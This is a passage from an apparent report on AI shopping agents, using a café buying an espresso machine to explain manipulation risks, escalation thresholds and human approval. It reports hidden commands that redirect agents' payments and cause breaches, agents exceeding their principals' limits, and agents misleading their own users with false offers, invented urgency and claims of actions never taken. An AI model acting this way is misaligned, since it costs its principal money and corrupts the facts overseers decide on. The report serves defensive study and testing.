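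In the simulated market, each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. Customers wanted specific dishes from Mexican restaurants or specific jobs from building contractors, along with features such as parking. The assistants searched for businesses, asked questions, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the assistants had instructions to find the cheapest one that did.

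GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when choosing among three well-matched businesses. But assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold. These rates don't measure how much money customers lost, since the first offer may have been as good as the others.

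Customers' total gain fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list produces more poor early offers, which the assistants accept.

They also let some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions, including invented awards and popularity claims, frightening stories about competitors, and hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, although strong hidden commands affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Hidden commands often redirected all of these three models' payments, and false credentials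 and popularity claims worked well on the two smaller ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted false credentials but still took the first offer. This suggests that resisting deception and comparing offers are separate skills, so an owner who wants both has to test for each one.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist manipulation better, but the preference for whatever comes first has not disappeared. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a seller can charge when a marketing cue makes its product more attractive to an AI shopper, and reports that a strong bias towards early options complicates the measurement. The café owner could keep early offers from having an advantage by telling her agent to collect offers until Wednesday evening and then compare them in random order.

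### When an agent takes the other side's role

Sometimes an agent stops representing its principal altogether. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study by the software company Salesforce, examined conversations in which an agent drops its assigned role and begins to speak or decide like its counterpart. In one example, a customer's agent booking a hotel room started talking like the hotel's agent and put together a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

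Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* describes a customer's agent trying to return a pair of shoes. The agent first asks for a full refund, then agrees that the shop's restocking fee is reasonable, and finally suggests a higher one. Adam Earle, who leads the research team, blames training that makes models helpful and agreeable, so that two of them can keep agreeing with each other. The story is an illustration, and Salesforce is developing products to address the problem, but its researchers' experiments show that this failure does happen.

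The study included more than 2,500 conversations between agents about hotel bookings, car sales, industrial supplies and medical advice. GPT-4o judged whether either agent had abandoned its role in each completed conversation, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The customer's agent echoed the other side more often than the seller's agent did, which is a concern for the café.

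| Customer's model | Share of completed sales conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13%, depending on the type of sale |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10%, depending on the type of sale |
| Llama 3.1, two sizes | 9.1% and 11.5% on average |

Size and reasoning explain little of this variation. Llama's smaller versions did better than several more capable models, and models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which gives some reason to keep negotiations short, although a longer conversation also offers more opportunities to echo.

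Shekkizhar and colleagues tested several remedies. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue helped somewhat, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed above 60%. Reminding agents of their roles at intervals disrupted the conversation. The best remedy was to require each reply to contain two fields, one stating the agent's role and the other its message, and to send only the message to the counterpart. This reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers couldn't test it on the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, so the 9% figure isn't comparable with the 70% peak.

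Echoing is hard to notice afterwards because the agents still close deals. The café's owner would see a completed purchase within her budget. She might discover the problem only if she read the messages and saw that her own agent had started explaining why the dealer deserved a better margin.

### Complying without question

An agent may keep its role and still accept too much. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with two ideas from research on human organisations. One is the *authority gradient*, a large difference in rank, experience or capability that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a captain. In their account, an AI agent may similarly be reluctant to challenge a request because its training favours agreeing with people and following instructions. The more capable side can also assume that the other understands more than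 it does and leave out necessary details.

A *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions define this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. A small misunderstanding can then pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. Suppose the café's agent orders delivery of the espresso machine for Thursday at noon, unaware that this is the café's busiest hour. The freight agent might notice the problem but say nothing because the order breaks no limit, and the booking agent would then reserve the van for that time.

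Their proposed remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", is for agents to recognise when a request is technically permitted but ambiguous in context, and then to question the delegator or ask a human to verify the request.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss requests from a delegator, which an agent should normally carry out. The dealer's agent has no authority over the café's agent, so none of its requests should fall within the zone. But its messages reach the model as text, just as the owner's do, so the model may comply with a confident request such as "please confirm receipt now so we can release the machine" as unthinkingly as it would with an instruction from her. Wang and colleagues counted 458 cases in which agents completed a confirmation before delivery or a proper inspection, in the three markets they ran for 30 simulated days under ordinary instructions.

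Clear authority might sometimes reduce echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues found much less of it when one agent played a doctor and the other a patient, and they suggest that the fixed hierarchy kept the roles apart. Authority gradients are still a worry, because an agent can stay in its role as the patient while accepting everything the doctor says.

### The cost of trusting nothing

It would be easy to conclude that the café's agent should verify everything. Suppose a machine with a sound boiler is worth $4,000 to the café and the price is $3,700. Buying it gains $300, but if the boiler turns out to be cracked, the café loses $700 after the repair. Let *f* be the chance that the dealer's claim is false. The mechanic always finds a crack, in which case the café walks away. The expected results are:

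buy without checking: 300 − 1,000*f*

pay the mechanic first: 300(1 − *f*) − 150

| Chance that the claim is false | Buy without checking | Pay the mechanic first | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $135 | $0 |
| 30% | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| 60% | −$300 | −$30 | $0 |

The café should defer to the dealer when the chance of a false claim is below about 21%, pay the mechanic when it is between 21% and 50%, and look for another machine when it is above 50%. An agent that insists on a mechanic when the chance is only 5% wastes $115 on average, and one that refuses to deal gives up $250. Both losses are harder to see than a cracked boiler, so an owner who judges her agent only by its bad purchases will push it to be too suspicious.

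A warranty can make deferring to a claim the best choice, because it discourages false claims and reduces the loss from any that are still made. The time a check takes also matters. If the mechanic can't come until Saturday, the check costs $150 and misses the Friday deadline.

Experiments on agent markets mostly measure how often agents are deceived, not how often they wrongly reject honest sellers. *Agent Bazaar* tests "Skeptical Guardians", buyers' agents designed to detect fraudulent listings. Versions that relied on prompted reflection became fragile in harder markets, while a trained version kept detecting fraud even when most listings were fraudulent. But an agent that rejected every listing would also catch every fraud, so before relying on a sceptical agent, its owner would want to know how many honest sellers it turns away.

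### Checks in order

The café's agent could put each claim through these checks, starting with the ones that cost nothing:

1. Is the message a claim or an instruction? The dealer's agent can supply information, but it cannot change the mandate. A request to confirm receipt early gets a refusal.
2. Would the answer change the decision or the price? If not, the agent can let the claim pass. It doesn't need to verify how many previous owners the machine had if the owner wouldn't care.
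3. How does the counterpart know? A service record is a better basis than a general statement about machines of this type. If the claim is really about the café, such as its wiring, the owner is the person to ask.
4. What would the dealer gain if the claim were false? The agent can usually accept a claim that earns the dealer nothing, or one that counts against it, such as an admission that the steam wand leaks.
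5. Can independent evidence settle the point for less than the mistake would probably cost? The agent should look for a source the dealer doesn't control, such as the technician who issued the invoice, other sellers' listings or a mechanic.
6. Will the dealer stand behind the claim? If so, the agent should get the warranty or bond into the signed checkout before paying.
7. If the claim still has no support, the agent should bargain as though the dealer had never made it. For the boiler, that means offering no more than the café would pay for a machine in unknown condition, or moving on to another seller.

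## When to ask a human

After weighing the dealer's claims, the café's agent may still be unsure whether to accept the offer. It can accept anyway or ask the owner. Asking takes up her time, but a bad deal costs her money, so the agent needs a way to compare the two.

### The basic rule

Suppose the owner would need twenty minutes to read the offer and answer, which she values at $20. If the agent buys a machine that doesn't suit the café, sending it back costs $400 in freight and fees. Let *c* be the cost of the review, *w* the cost of a wrong purchase and *p* the probability that accepting is right. Assume for now that the owner always answers correctly and that the dealer waits for her. The expected costs are:

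accept alone: (1 − *p*)*w*

ask first: *c*

Asking is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*. Dividing both sides by *w* and rearranging gives the rule:

ask when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

For the café, the *escalation threshold* is 1 − 20/400 = 0.95, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. Accepting without asking costs $40 on average at 90% confidence, twice the cost of asking, and $12 at 97%.

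The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. The owner can answer the question about the 240-volt circuit in ten seconds. If that costs her at most $1, the agent should ask unless it is 99.75% sure. For a $25 box of filters that would be worthless if wrong, a $20 review makes sense only when the agent is less than 20% sure the filters are right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a more general formula, with the reviewer's chance of being right in place of the 1. If the owner were right only 98% of the time, for example, the café's threshold would fall to 93%.

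*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 on programs that could decline to classify an input, an approach now known as selective prediction. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule assumes whoever takes over is always right. A later field, learning to defer, drops that assumption and trains programs to hand cases to experts who also make mistakes. In that field, "defer" means something closer to "escalate". *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists versions with several experts and versions that withstand deliberate interference. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, an office assistant that estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting.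 Depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar itself.

### When the seller may not wait

An email will still be there after the user has thought about it, but another buyer may take a used espresso machine in the meantime. The basic rule doesn't account for this, so this report adds its own extension below.

Let *q* be the probability that the seller leaves during the wait, and *g* the value of a good deal to the buyer. Losing the machine only hurts the café if the deal was good, which has probability *p*. The expected costs become:

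accept alone: (1 − *p*)*w*

ask first: *c* + *qpg*

Asking is cheaper when *c* + *qpg* < *w* − *pw*. Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives *p*(*w* + *qg*) < *w* − *c*, and therefore:

ask when *p* < (*w* − *c*) / (*w* + *qg*)

At $3,700, a suitable machine leaves the café $300 better off. If the dealer has a 25% chance of selling to someone else during the wait, the threshold is:

(400 − 20) / (400 + 0.25 × 300) = 380/475 = 0.80

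An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask a human if the dealer will wait, but accept if there is a one-in-four chance that the dealer won't. When *q* is zero, the formula reduces to the basic rule.

The agent can also refuse the offer, which gains and loses nothing. Asking a human yields (1 − *q*)*pg* − *c* on average, so it is better than refusing only when *p* is above *c* / ((1 − *q*)*g*).

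| Chance that the seller leaves | Refuse if confidence is below | Ask if it is between | Accept if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 7% and 95% | 95% |
| 25% | 9% | 9% and 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 13% | 13% and 69% | 69% |
| 75% | 27% | 27% and 61% | 61% |
| 90% | 57% | never | 57% |

The range in which asking a human makes sense shrinks as the seller becomes less patient, and disappears once the chance of losing the machine passes about 88%.

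This extension is weak because it relies on an estimate of *q*, which the dealer's agent has an incentive to influence. An agent that is 90% sure should switch from asking to accepting once it puts the chance of losing the machine above about 7%. The dealer's agent could easily push the estimate past that point by mentioning another buyer at three o'clock, whether or not the buyer exists. A better guide is how quickly similar machines disappear from other sellers' listings.

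### Buying time

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) addresses a related problem in which colleagues, rather than a seller, were waiting. The system it describes, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered meals. In an early version, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while everyone else sat in the meeting room.

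The developers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which the agent decided by itself. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence of steps. For example, an agent might ask a person, postpone a meeting to give them more time to answer, ask again, and only then decide for itself. In their model, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus the harm caused by the delay, averaged over the times at which the person might answer. The agent plans the whole sequence in advance, so it would choose one long postponement over 50 short ones if that annoyed people less.

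The café's agent can buy time too, by asking the dealer to hold the machine. Suppose the dealer would do this for $10, and the agent is 90% sure that the deal is good:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept alone | 0.1 × $400 = $40 |
| Ask while the dealer is free to sell | $20 + 0.25 × 0.9 × $300 = $87.50 |
| Pay for a hold, then ask | $10 + $20 = $30 |

With the hold, asking the owner is again the best choice. But the café's mandate allows only one payment, so the owner would have to permit a holding fee beforehand.

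The owner also has to decide what happens if she never replies. Under her mandate, the agent lets the offer lapse, which prevents the kind of mistake Electric Elves made when time ran out. This rule can cost her money. An agent that is 80% sure accepting is right would gain $160 on average by accepting at the deadline, since 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 400 = 160. She gives up that money so that the agent can never treat her silence as consent.

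### Deals that need a fixed rule

For some deals, the agent should ask however confident it is.

An irreversible mistake may cost far more than $400. If a dealer wants an irrevocable bank transfer, the café could lose the whole $4,000, which raises the reliability threshold for acting without asking to 1 − 20/4,000, or 99.5%. Hardly anyone could tell whether an agent meets that threshold, because a tester would need about 600 comparable deals without an error to be reasonably confident that it is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. Always asking a human costs $20 per deal and makes that test unnecessary.

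Unusual deals are also difficult because an agent's past results show how reliable its confidence is only for the kinds of deal it has made before. If a dealer offers to lease the machine with an option to buy, the agent may report 97% confidence, but there are no earlier leases to check that figure against.

When a deal falls outside the mandate, as the grinder does, the owner hasn't given the agent the right to decide, even if it is 99% sure that she would like the deal and is correct.

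A persuasive message can't change a fixed rule that runs in code, such as the wallet's spending limit. Users of Electric Elves wanted such guarantees, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that could forbid an agent from taking a particular action or force it to hand over a particular decision.

| Trigger for asking the owner | Reason | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| The seller wants a payment that nobody can reverse | The café could lose the full price | Payment method |
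| The terms exclude returns | A wrong machine costs much more than $400 | Whether the signed checkout includes a return period |
| The agent has never made this type of deal | Its confidence has no record behind it | Past deals of the same type |
| The deal includes extra goods or exceeds $4,000 | The owner has not delegated the decision | List of items and total price |

Each trigger will sometimes interrupt the owner about a good deal, so a long list of triggers would bring back the work she wanted to avoid. The owner should reserve fixed rules for cases where an error would be very expensive or where she wants to decide herself. The threshold can cover the other cases, if the agent can follow it.

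### Whether models follow the rule

*Act or Escalate?* tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate more highly. The paper also tested six models on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where they asked a human at least 68% of the time.

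For each case, the model made a prediction, saw its own answer and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most prompts included a clue with a stated accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

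| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask a human more often than not even if its answer were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold, since those of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are 38 points apart. The threshold is a rough measure because several models' escalation rates went up and down instead of falling steadily.

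These differences could matter a great deal to the café. Suppose the agent's chance of being right on a deal is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and it knows the chance exactly. The average cost per deal, including review time, wrong purchases and good machines lost while waiting, would be:

| Agent asks below | Dealer waits | Dealer leaves with probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | $80 | $85 |
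| 80% | $28 | $57 |
| 95% | $19 | $68 |
| 100% (always asks) | $20 | $76 |

With a patient dealer, always asking costs only $1 more than the best rule, while a threshold like Qwen3.5-9B's costs four times as much. With an impatient dealer, asking too often also becomes expensive. An owner who cannot find out her agent's threshold would do better to start with an agent that asks too often, at least for purchases with costs like these.

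### When confidence is wrong

Following the rule also requires *calibration*, a match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the café's agent overestimates its chances by ten points, a 95% threshold works like an 85% one. The owner can't fix this by raising the threshold ten points, because an agent with a 105% threshold would ask every time.

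The researchers then removed the clue about accuracy and compared how often each model asked for help against its earlier results, to infer how accurate it believed itself to be. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases, or 66%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated theirs in most groups. On average GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an inferred belief of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An agent that is well calibrated on average may therefore be poorly calibrated for a specific task, such as buying espresso machines.

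Agents have shown larger errors on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that finished solutions to 100 programming problems were correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had solved 35% of the problems, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 27%. When asked partway through a task, GPT and Claude usually became less confident as the work went on, but their confidence fell about as much when they went on to succeed as when they went on to fail.

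Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. It lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad solutions alike, so an ordinary statistical correction worked better for that model. The other two models lost more confidence in the bad solutions, although the difference could be due to chance. The café's agent might similarly list what could be wrong with a deal before it rates its confidence. Asking a second model offers limited reassurance. When asked before the work began whether the solution would succeed, all three models gave the same answer in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared answers were correct.

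A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that self-reported confidence can help rank cases, but shouldn't be read as a probability without correcting it against past results. If only 80% of the deals an agent rated at 95% turned out well, the company that supplies the agent can treat a 95% rating as 80%. A single café won't make enough purchases to calculate this correction, but the company that supplies its agent might have enough data.

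### Teaching a model the rule

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad a mistake is compared with asking a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, which means a model should ask when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. They then counted how often each model made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
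| No cost statement, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost statement and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both, because reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it ask less often. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users switch its reasoning off completely. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The practical step for an owner is to put the $20 and the $400 in the agent's instructions and choose a model that reasons before it acts.

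Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the clue, multiplying the chance of an error by its cost and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases on all four main tasks, including the films, which were not in its training data. It made one error when the researchers stated the costs in dollars.

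However, this success depended on the clue. Without it, the trained model scored about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. It did the same arithmetic but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Many decisions were still right because the stakes were so extreme that the exact figure didn't matter. When an error cost only four times as much as a question, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. The model had learned to use a probability it was given, but it still couldn't reliably estimate one itself. A café's agent is rarely told that 91% of similar purchases went well, so its supplier would have to provide that figure from past deals.

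### When a counterpart is present

*Act or Escalate?* tested models only on yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and nobody was bargaining with them. No seller could leave, invent a deadline or slip an instruction into an offer. The results show how a model treats uncertainty without that pressure. The café's agent may act differently when a dealer's agent presses it for an answer.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to the café's situation. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on negotiations about refunds, bills, deposits and sales. Each agent had one price it could accept on its own and a worse one it could never go beyond. It had to ask its principal before accepting anything in between or sharing certain documents. Depending on the model, agents ignored these requirements in 2% to 23% of negotiations, although asking took only one of their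 ten turns.

In some negotiations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. After that, 13% of the deals agents made met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu replayed each situation with different tactics from the counterpart, and in several versions kept the counterpart's concessions the same. Commands hidden in its messages were the most harmful, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. Breaches included revealed secrets and unauthorised deals. False urgency and invented legal limits had no measurable effect. This is encouraging, but the counterpart's lines came from templates, and a dealer's agent that adapts its pressure to the conversation might be more effective. The tests also left out the most capable commercial models and mostly ran with reasoning switched off.

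For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, he added code that blocked unauthorised commitments. This removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, which supports the use of fixed rules. The agent still revealed confidential information, because the code did not read its messages. Instructions from an earlier loyalty test reduced breaches mainly by making the agent too cautious, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

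*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents ask a human. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some, an agent worked alone with its principal's preferences in its instructions. In others, it could consult a simulated user privately at any point and needed that user's consent to a deal.

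Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. A user who only answered "I'll leave it to you" brought no improvement, so the gain came from what users told their agents. When users talked with their agents before the negotiation and gave only that answer to everything else, the gain was 7.0%, about half the total. This is a good reason for the café's agent to ask its questions before it contacts the dealer, when no seller is waiting and a question takes only the owner's time.

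But in 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled its own user. It misreported what the other side had offered, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented urgency. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading the user did not improve the deals. The basic rule assumes that the owner sees the facts, so her answer is less valuable when the agent distorts the question. If her agent reports a deadline, it should attach the dealer's message.

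Neither Liu's experiments nor those of Pan and colleagues increased the risk that the counterpart would leave while an agent consulted its principal. They therefore can't show whether agents would lower their threshold from 95% to 80% when they should, or drop it much further at the first mention of another buyer.

### A test before deployment

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend measuring each model's threshold before deployment, because thresholds differ so much between models. Their method needs a few additions for an agent that bargains.

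1. Set the target. Estimate the cost of a review, the cost of an error, the value of a good deal and the chance that a seller leaves. For the café, the target is 95% with a patient dealer and 80% with an impatient one.
2. Prepare offers with known chances of being right. Each could include a clue, such as "90% of machines with this kind of service record arrived in working order". The accuracy should range from about 60% to nearly 100%, with at least 100 offers at each level. With 100 offers, the measured escalation rate is typically off by up to five percentage points, and with 250 by about three.
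3. Run the agent, plot how often it asks against the stated accuracy, and find where the curve crosses 50%. That point is its threshold.
4. Remove the clues and run the offers again. If the agent asks as rarely as it did at a stated accuracy of 95% but is right only 80% of the time, it is overconfident by 15 points.
5. Repeat the test against a counterpart that applies pressure, keeping the offers, clues and number of turns the same.
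6. Test the fixed rules separately. Here a single miss is a failure, and even 300 attempts without one leave room for a true failure rate of about 1%.

For the pressure round, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) suggests ultimatums, false urgency and repeated demands. Liu's results are a reason to add hidden commands. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) has a harsher version, in which one agent can put a permanent bad review on the record of the other's principal, or report the other agent for misconduct and perhaps get it suspended. A dealer's agent on a marketplace could make similar threats. In that experiment, 44.7% of the negotiations under coercion ended without a deal, all because they ran out of turns. By mistake, these negotiations had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, so they are hard to compare with the others.

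Invented results for the café's agent might look like this:

| Stated accuracy | Asks the owner, no pressure | Asks the owner, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 98% | 44% | 24% |

Without pressure, the curve crosses 50% at an accuracy of 95%, which is the café's target for a patient dealer. Under pressure, it crosses at 85%. If the dealer's agent has only made threats and repeated itself, the café's costs haven't changed, so the threshold should stay at 95%. A lower threshold would be right if the café's agent had good evidence that the machine was about to sell. The tester should therefore include some offers where the café could really lose the machine, and check that its agent responds more to the evidence than to the dealer's tone.

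The crossing point can also make a poor result look good. A perfect agent would ask every time below 95% and never above it. Even without pressure, this one accepts a fifth of the offers that have an 80% chance of being right. Each acceptance costs $80 on average, when a question would have cost $20. The tester should look at the whole curve and count needless questions as well as missed ones.

A café owner buying one espresso machine won't run hundreds of trial negotiations to test her agent, but the agent's supplier could, and she can ask for the results. She should also ask for new results whenever the supplier changes the model, because even two models from the same developer can have very different thresholds for asking a human.

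## Making human approval work

The 80% escalation threshold for an impatient dealer assumed that the owner always answers correctly, but asking her is useful only to the extent that she catches mistakes. She may approve a bad deal because she is busy serving a customer, or because her agent's last ten requests were all fine.

The following arithmetic is this report's own. The costs stay the same: $20 for a review, $400 for a wrong purchase, and a 25% chance of losing a good machine worth $300 to the café while the agent waits. Suppose the owner catches half of the bad deals and never rejects a good one, and that a bad machine is still for sale when she replies. If *p* is the probability that accepting is right, the expected costs are:

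accept alone: 400(1 − *p*)

ask first: 20 + 75*p* + 200(1 − *p*)

The 75*p* is the risk of losing a good machine, and the 200(1 − *p*) comes from the bad deals she approves. Asking is cheaper when 20 + 75*p* < 200 − 200*p*, which gives:

ask when *p* < (200 − 20) / (200 + 75) ≈ 0.65

If other buyers bought bad machines as quickly as good ones, the wait would prevent some of her mistakes and the threshold would be about 0.71. For a reviewer who catches a share *d* of bad deals, the general rule is to ask when *p* < (*dw* − *c*) / (*dw* + *qg*), where the other letters mean the same as before.

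A careless reviewer also makes asking less useful when the agent has little confidence in a deal. An agent with a careful owner should ask rather than refuse once it is more than 9% sure the deal is good, but an agent with this careless owner should refuse unless it is at least 52% sure, because she would approve too many bad deals.

The lower threshold doesn't mean the agent has become safer. When it is 80% sure and the dealer will wait, accepting without asking costs $80 on average, asking a careful owner costs $20, and asking the careless one costs $60. Making the careless owner careful would save $40 per question, twice the cost of the review.

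### How many bad requests people catch

Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) caught roughly half of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, approving between 40% and 67% depending on the permission system. The experiment also tested rules that users wrote in advance, much like the café's mandate. In its first randomised sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval at the time. So an owner who has written a careful mandate still has reason to review the unusual deals.

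A much larger test had worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks its user before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why an automated check would replace most of these requests. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than a café owner spending $4,000.

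If the owner were no better than those testers, the range in which her agent should ask would almost disappear:

| Share of bad deals the owner catches | Ask if the dealer waits and confidence is | Ask if the dealer leaves with probability 25% and confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% to 95% | 9% to 80% |
| 50% | 44% to 90% | 52% to 65% |
| 13.6% | 57% to 63% | never |
| 5% | never | never |

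A reviewer who catches 5% of $400 mistakes saves an average of $20 per review if every deal is bad, and less otherwise, so a $20 review at best breaks even.

The decline over a session is an example of *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Ordinary users show signs of it too. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The gap suggests that people are still willing to disagree when a request gives them something substantial to judge, but it doesn't measure carelessness directly, because most commands are probably harmless and plans may be wrong more often.

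Many users eventually stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in automatic approval may have another explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

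Watching an agent and interrupting it works better for programming than for buying. The café can't recall a payment as easily as a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and two agents can finish a deal before the owner notices. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. To stop a purchase, the owner has to intervene before her agent accepts the deal.

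### Choosing what reaches the owner

Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe, because the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. A system is therefore safest when it asks for approval of some, but not all, of the actions that carry risk.

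The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring human approval at a few significant points, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as a delivery route twice the typical length. Users can add their own approval points, such as purchases above a certain amount. The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that automates office work. Its agent resolves about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, because staff can reverse the results, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account comes from Dayos and gives no error rates.

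IMDA also recommends checking the reviewers. If they rarely reject or change anything, or reply very quickly, they may be approving without reading. Both signs are ambiguous, because a good agent also gives its owner little to reject. A company that supplies shopping agents could measure more directly how often owners catch bad deals by occasionally asking them to approve one it knows is bad, with no money at stake, much as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands.

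### Several agents and one owner

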